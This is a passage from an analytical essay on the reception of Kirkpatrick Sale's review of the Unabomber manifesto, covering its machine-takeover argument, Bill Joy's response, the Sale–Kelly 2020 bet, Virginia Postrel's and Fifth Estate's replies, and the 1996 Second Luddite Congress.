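In the second case, a tiny elite controls the large systems and everyone else is superfluous. A ruthless elite might exterminate the masses, while a humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. A kind-hearted elite might look after everybody and provide wholesome hobbies, but it would have to alter people psychologically or biologically to make a purposeless life bearable. FC compares these people to domestic animals and says they may be happy but would not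 be free.

He also considers what happens if artificial intelligence fails. Machines would still take over the simpler jobs, creating a growing surplus of less able workers and placing heavier demands on the rest. Or people might keep busy shining each other's shoes and waiting on each other's tables, which he finds contemptible.

The argument about gradual dependence is the best part, because it doesn't assume malice and each step is reasonable by itself. It is structured like his argument about cars. The argument about the elite is weaker, since he assumes that a few people would hold control and does not consider whether voters or courts could prevent it. Fifth Estate objected that people already depend on machines to stay alive, so what he recommends now would already be the suicide that FC warns of in the future.

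The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted from these paragraphs at length in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He took the dangers seriously but thought there were too many people and too little nature left for anyone to go back. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage in Kurzweil's book before learning that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but felt he had to answer the argument, and he put the passage near the start of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article in Wired in April 2000. He proposed giving up research into the most dangerous technologies, in particular some kinds of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics.

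Oddly, Sale passed over the pages about computers, though he had smashed a computer on stage that January. Perhaps they interested him less because they start from the assumption that industrial society survives, and he did not expect it to.

### The bet on 2020

In 1995, a few months before the essay, Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of Wired, interviewed Sale for the magazine and pressed him to say when industrial civilization would collapse. Sale named 2020. Kelly offered to bet $1,000 that the world would not even be close to such a disaster by then, and Sale accepted. Sale said the disaster would combine a global economic collapse that left the dollar worthless, conflict between rich and poor both within and between countries, and significant environmental disasters.

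William Patrick, an editor who had worked with both men on their books, held the stakes and acted as judge. Steven Levy reported in Wired in January 2021 that Patrick easily decided the economic question in Kelly's favor, since currencies still worked and the stock market was near a record high. He thought Sale had a much better case on the environment. But the bet required the disasters to converge, so he ruled for Kelly by a narrow margin.

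Sale refused to accept that he had lost, arguing that the trend of events put the world much closer to his prediction than to Kelly's. That trend may be a reason to worry about the climate, but Sale had bet on the state of the world in a particular year, and a trend can continue for decades without producing a collapse. The ruling does not settle the manifesto's own forecast, because FC gave the system 40 to 100 years, which runs to 2095, and thought it might survive.

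## The replies, and the public image of neo-Luddism

### Comparisons made before the essay

Two months before The Nation published the essay, someone showed the manifesto to Kevin Kelly, the Wired editor who had bet against Sale's prediction of collapse. Kelly said that if he didn't know better, he would think the author "sounds a lot like Kirkpatrick Sale." Fifth Estate repeated the remark in 1996, citing an article in New York magazine dated July 24, 1995. The newspapers did not print their excerpts until August 2, so Kelly may have seen only part of the text.

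Once the whole manifesto was in print, Kelly noticed a different resemblance. On September 21 he posted a message to the WELL, an online discussion forum, saying that the bomber "is a nerd" and "one of us", because he had laid out his argument like a computer science paper and it was as tidy as his bombs. Mark Dery, a critic of computer culture who quotes the message in *Wild Nature* (1996), thought the likeness extended to politics. The bomber wanted to break society into small, autonomous units, while Wired's editors admired decentralization, and both had contempt for conventional politics.

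A few weeks before Sale's essay, The Nation had also run "Unabummer" (August 28/September 4), an attack on the bomber by the columnist Alexander Cockburn. The anarchist writer John Zerzan quotes several phrases from the column in *Whose Unabomber?* (Zerzan, 1995), but he is very hostile to it, so his summary needs some caution. According to Zerzan, Cockburn traced the bomber's "homicidal political nuttiness" to an irrational tradition in American anarchism and wrote of a "rotted-out romanticism of the individual and of nature". None of the quoted phrases is about Sale, though critics often accused him of romanticism too.

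Bob Black, another anarchist, answered Cockburn in a letter to the editor, which was unpublished when Zerzan quoted it. Black gladly accepted the connection with anarchism, saying that the bomber expressed "the best and the predominant thinking" among North American anarchists. It is not clear whether readers also wrote to the magazine about Sale's essay, or whether Sale answered any of his own critics.

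Other radicals were already trying to distance themselves from the Unabomber. In the spring of 1995 Judi Bari of Earth First! called him "a sociopath" and said that nobody in the radical environmental movement was calling for violence. That summer Slingshot, a radical paper in Berkeley, complained that he was exposing activists to government repression. They were probably responding to people who connected them with him.

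### Postrel's accusation

Virginia Postrel, then editor of the libertarian magazine Reason, made the most serious accusation against Sale. Her column *Unabomber* ran in the Los Angeles Times on September 25, 1995, the cover date of Sale's essay. She acknowledged that Sale defended the bomber's "crucial message" but not his methods, yet she still called the bomber "the violent arm of Sale's movement of resistance."

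Postrel based her argument on what the manifesto says about science. FC denies that scientists work out of curiosity and treats research on an obscure chemical or the classification of a beetle as a surrogate activity. He also looks forward to a time when few technical books survive. Postrel concluded that he was at war with the pursuit of knowledge as well as with machines. She then cited the end of *Rebels Against the Future*, where Sale quotes the philosopher George Grant on the "darkness" that covers the West because of its long effort to overcome chance. Sale explains this effort as the triumph of the scientific mind and what it has built. In Postrel's view, both Sale and the bomber described human achievement as darkness.

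The quotation from Grant shows that Sale objected to a way of thinking as well as to particular machines. He told Kupfer that environmentalists had to recognize that Western civilization itself was polluted and needed to be "dispensed with". His milder statements, about communities choosing their technologies, can make him sound closer to the mainstream than he was.

The violent arm of a movement acts with the rest of it, or at least for the same ends, and Kaczynski did neither. His first bomb went off in 1978, long before Glendinning and Sale revived the Luddites' name, and Fleming has traced his main ideas to three academics, none of whom was Sale. His aims also differed from Sale's. If a community voted to keep its power station, it would be making the kind of choice Sale recommended, but Kaczynski would still want the station destroyed.

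Postrel anticipates this kind of objection when she remarks that terrorists "don't have to hide their full agendas", which implies that Sale did. If so, any apparent difference between the two men could be explained by Sale hiding his views, and no evidence could show that they disagreed. Her reasoning would also implicate people she did not want to accuse. Wired's editors shared some of the bomber's politics, as Dery pointed out, but that did not make him the violent arm of Wired. Esther Dyson, a technology investor quoted in Fifth Estate, called the bomber a maniac who was "asking valid questions", which is roughly what Sale thought.

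Postrel is more careful in her last paragraph. She says that agreeing with a terrorist's philosophy is not the same as endorsing terrorism, but that this particular philosophy amounts to a war on the "hope and glory of the human race." This criticism of Sale's ideas would be just as strong or weak if the bomber had never existed, so the phrase "violent arm" brings three murders into the argument unnecessarily.

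Zerzan came much closer to the position she described. He objected to mail bombs because they were "too random" and could easily kill children or mail carriers, which he said was not justifiable. But he called the people building the new technologies "little Eichmanns" and asked whether it was unethical to try to stop them. His objection covered only the harm to bystanders, while Sale's, though mostly tactical, covered the whole campaign.

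Sale did make himself easy to criticize. Five days before it ran Postrel's column, the Los Angeles Times printed *Heed the Message, Not the Messenger* (1995), an opinion piece apparently by Sale. The writer compares the bomber with "fanatics" in the Middle East, Ireland, Somalia and Oklahoma City, and bets that most such people are not madmen. He may well be right, but when a writer asks readers to pay less attention to a killer's methods, some will wonder how much those methods bother him.

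### Fifth Estate on being named

Sale had drawn a similar connection himself when he guessed that Fifth Estate, an anti-technology paper in Detroit, had influenced the bomber most. David Watson, who wrote the paper's long reply under the pseudonym T. Fulano, called it "utterly irresponsible, even contemptible" to offer such speculation "with the cops standing by".

Watson had good reason to be angry. While Sale was writing, the FBI was investigating environmental radicals on the West Coast. According to Watson, it was also obtaining subpoenas for the membership records of the History of Science Society and the subscription list of the journal Critical Sociology. A small paper full of attacks on technology was likely to get the same treatment. Sale knew what the agents were looking for, because they had hand-delivered the manifesto to him. Watson does not report that the FBI acted on Sale's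 guess, so the damage may have been slight, but Sale risked other people's privacy for a parenthetical remark that he gave no evidence for.

Watson argued that Fifth Estate shared with the bomber only what Sale did, a sense of urgency about technological disaster and a distrust of industrial promises. Sale could have answered Postrel in almost the same words. People can hold the same opinions without having influenced one another or wanting the same thing, and Sale forgot this when he wrote about Fifth Estate.

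Watson had experienced a minor version of this when his co-workers teased him about being the Unabomber because he was open about his Luddite views. The FBI's hotline received at least 20,000 tips before the arrest, and Watson admitted that he would probably never know whether anyone had seriously suspected him.

Even so, Watson called the essay "one of the better discussions I saw in the press." He did not accuse Sale of being too kind to the bomber. If anything, Sale had rejected the bombings more plainly than Watson did. Watson thought the bombings had given the police another excuse to harass activists, and he believed only majorities could bring about the change he wanted. But he wrote that "we need neither condemn nor condone" the bomber, and he asked for a pardon on grounds of insanity, which he attributed more to society than to the bomber.

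### Sympathetic readers

In the Utne Reader of March 1996, Monika Bauerlein agreed with Sale's low opinion of the manifesto's prose and quoted his admission that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views." She added that the bomber could have taken some of his points straight from Sale's books, or from Chellis Glendinning, Jeremy Rifkin, Bill McKibben, Wendell Berry and several other writers.

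Postrel had listed Rifkin and Sale among the manifesto's ancestors to discredit them. Bauerlein meant her list to show that many people had doubts about industrial technology and that the bomber was only the most notorious of them. The others she described included the Lead Pencil Club, which the publisher Bill Henderson founded for people who disliked computers, and people who had lost jobs to automation or found industrial waste in their backyards. The club's forthcoming book had a contribution from the television journalist Ted Koppel.

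Michael Weinstein, a political scientist at Purdue University, had ignored the manifesto until a student and a colleague urged him to read it. In an opinion article written after the arrest, Weinstein called it the most profound work of social theory he had read in the Clinton era. Its prediction that technology would redesign human beings and finally replace them impressed him most.

Weinstein credited Sale with observing that the bomber's praise of "wild nature" was propaganda. Sale had meant this as a criticism, but Weinstein counted it in the bomber's favor because he thought it showed a realist, not a romantic dreaming of the wilderness. Weinstein also went well beyond the text when he wrote that the bomber "announces that he doesn't believe" in the myth of nature. FC only advises against promoting a religion of nature unless one really believes in it. Sale's observation remains one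 side of a dispute, and Fleming cites the essay for the view that the bomber's claim to be fighting for nature was insincere.

### How quotation changed the essay

Postrel quoted Sale's phrase "a rational and serious man" and replied that the manifesto was the work of a monster. She left out that Sale also described the bomber as narrow, cold-blooded and somewhat incoherent. A reader who knew the essay only from her column would have thought Sale admired the bomber much more than he did. Some summaries of the manifesto's reception now shorten Sale's view even further, to the claim that the bomber was "a rational man" with reasonable beliefs. Sale may have used those exact words in a different article, but as a summary of the essay they leave out most of what he disliked.

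The most surprising alteration of Sale's words appeared in his own magazine, The Nation. In 2015 it marked the anniversary of Kaczynski's arrest with an extract from the essay, under a quotation in which Sale says he "would agree with the Unabomber's general position that 'revolution is necessary.'" Sale had written "would agree" only about the failure of reform. He had qualified his statement about revolution with "might" and "in certain circumstances," which the quotation left out. The editors joined the start of the first statement to the end of the second without marking the cut.

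They did keep the next sentence, in which Sale says he can't work out what kind of revolution the bomber has in mind. The extract below has the full wording, so anyone who reads on can see the difference. But people tend to remember and repeat headlines, and this one made Sale appear to endorse revolution on a page about a murderer's arrest. The page also calls the extract "Sale's review of the manifesto", although it is a single paragraph and leaves out his judgment that the bombings were "simple madness".

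Most of these changes make Sale seem closer to the bomber than he was. That was to be expected, because his essay both strongly praised and strongly criticized the manifesto. People had more reason to quote the praise, which was surprising from a writer with no connection to the bomber.

### The Second Luddite Congress

The Second Luddite Congress, as its organizers called it, gave neo-Luddites a chance to explain themselves in person in April 1996. About 250 delegates met for three days in a Quaker meetinghouse in Barnesville, Ohio. Lionel Basney, an English professor who attended, described the meeting in Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress*. He admits there had never been a first congress, although perhaps a thousand people had gathered at Stockport in April 1812 and planned to meet again.

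The congress happened to open a few days after Kaczynski's arrest, which Basney says made the delegates more aware of the suspicion they would face. They called for a "Revolution of Hearts" that would spread through neighborhoods of belief and practice, rather than an uprising. The sessions resembled Quaker worship or a town meeting, with children playing in and around them. One man said he was "one of the enemy" because he worked for an engineering firm, but nobody treated him as an enemy.

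The organizers had chosen nonviolence before the arrest. In March, Bauerlein reported that Scott Savage, who ran the Quaker Center for Plain Living, was planning a congress to promote "nonresistant Luddism", which would transform industrial society without confrontation. The bombings were famous by then and may have influenced how Savage described his approach, but Quakers had opposed violence for centuries. Bauerlein wondered whether Savage's approach had any better chance of success than smashing machines.

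Basney argued that the bomber's "solitary, vicious banditry" had nothing to do with the original Luddites, who in his account acted openly and took care to distinguish machines from people. This is somewhat too favorable to the Luddites, since Sale himself acknowledged that they had turned to violence against people and lost support because of it. Basney is more convincing on neo-Luddites' attitude to technology. He says that being against technology as such would mean being against pencils and coffee cups, and he quotes Wendell Berry as being less against technology than "for community". Glendinning had said much the same in 1990, in the sentence that Sale left out of his summary.

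Sale gave the keynote address and presided over the final session, where the delegates deliberated. Some later accounts also credit him with a major part in writing the congress's statement, which defined neo-Luddites as people who reject violent action. Basney does not say who wrote it, but Sale's role at the congress shows that he was willing to lead a meeting with a nonviolent program.

Sale kept to this position afterwards. In a February 1997 article for Le Monde diplomatique on America's new Luddites, he described a leaderless movement of separate groups. Because nobody is in charge of such a movement, it can hardly have a violent arm, but it also has no means of expelling a bomber who claims to share its ideas. Sale has also said that neo-Luddites do not want to commit violence or vandalism. The claim about vandalism is hard to accept from him, because his own survey of the movement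 included people who sabotaged logging equipment, and he had smashed a computer with a sledgehammer.

### What shaped the movement's image

Nobody seems to have measured what the public thought of neo-Luddites before and after the essay, so the only evidence of its effect is what people wrote at the time. The association with violence was certainly older than the essay and came from the original Luddites. Kelly had opened his interview with Sale, published in June 1995, by asking what the Luddites had accomplished "other than arson and a lot of vandalism".

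Sale's stage performance strengthened the association. Months before he read the manifesto, he smashed a computer in front of 1,500 people at New York's Town Hall. In a passage of his Wired interview preserved by Elon University, he said it was "astonishing how good it made me feel". According to Fifth Estate, his book and these performances had made him the media's official neo-Luddite. Bauerlein, who was on his side, began her article by calling the computer smashing a performance, then said the bomber's killings were one too, "in a creepier sense".

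The bombings and the manifesto drew far more attention than anything Sale did. Bauerlein dates the surge of interest in neo-Luddism to the manifesto's publication, and says the headline writers soon moved on. Much of the attention consisted of jokes about the bomber. Fifth Estate describes sweatshirts with the police sketch and the words "There's a package for you", and a write-in campaign to elect him president. The New York Times also interviewed Zerzan, whom it called a "prominent anarchist", so Sale was not the only writer journalists connected with the case.

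Even then, many people thought Luddites were more ridiculous than dangerous. In *Man Vs. Machine*, a hostile review of Sale's book in Reason, the economic historian Joel Mokyr wrote that the opponents of technology were "neither fools nor demons" and predicted that the neo-Luddites would "inspire derision". He did not mention the Unabomber. Sale did not mention him either when Kupfer asked, in an interview published a few months after the arrest, whether people misunderstood the Luddites. Sale's example of the word's bad reputation was someone who says, "I'm no Luddite, but I can't reset the clock in my VCR."

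The essay probably affected Sale's own reputation more than the movement's. He was the best-known neo-Luddite, and his critics could easily quote the few phrases in which he praised the manifesto without the rest of the essay. But Postrel could have made her accusation without the essay, because she took the "movement of resistance" and the passage about darkness from *Rebels Against the Future*, which Sale had finished before he saw the manifesto.
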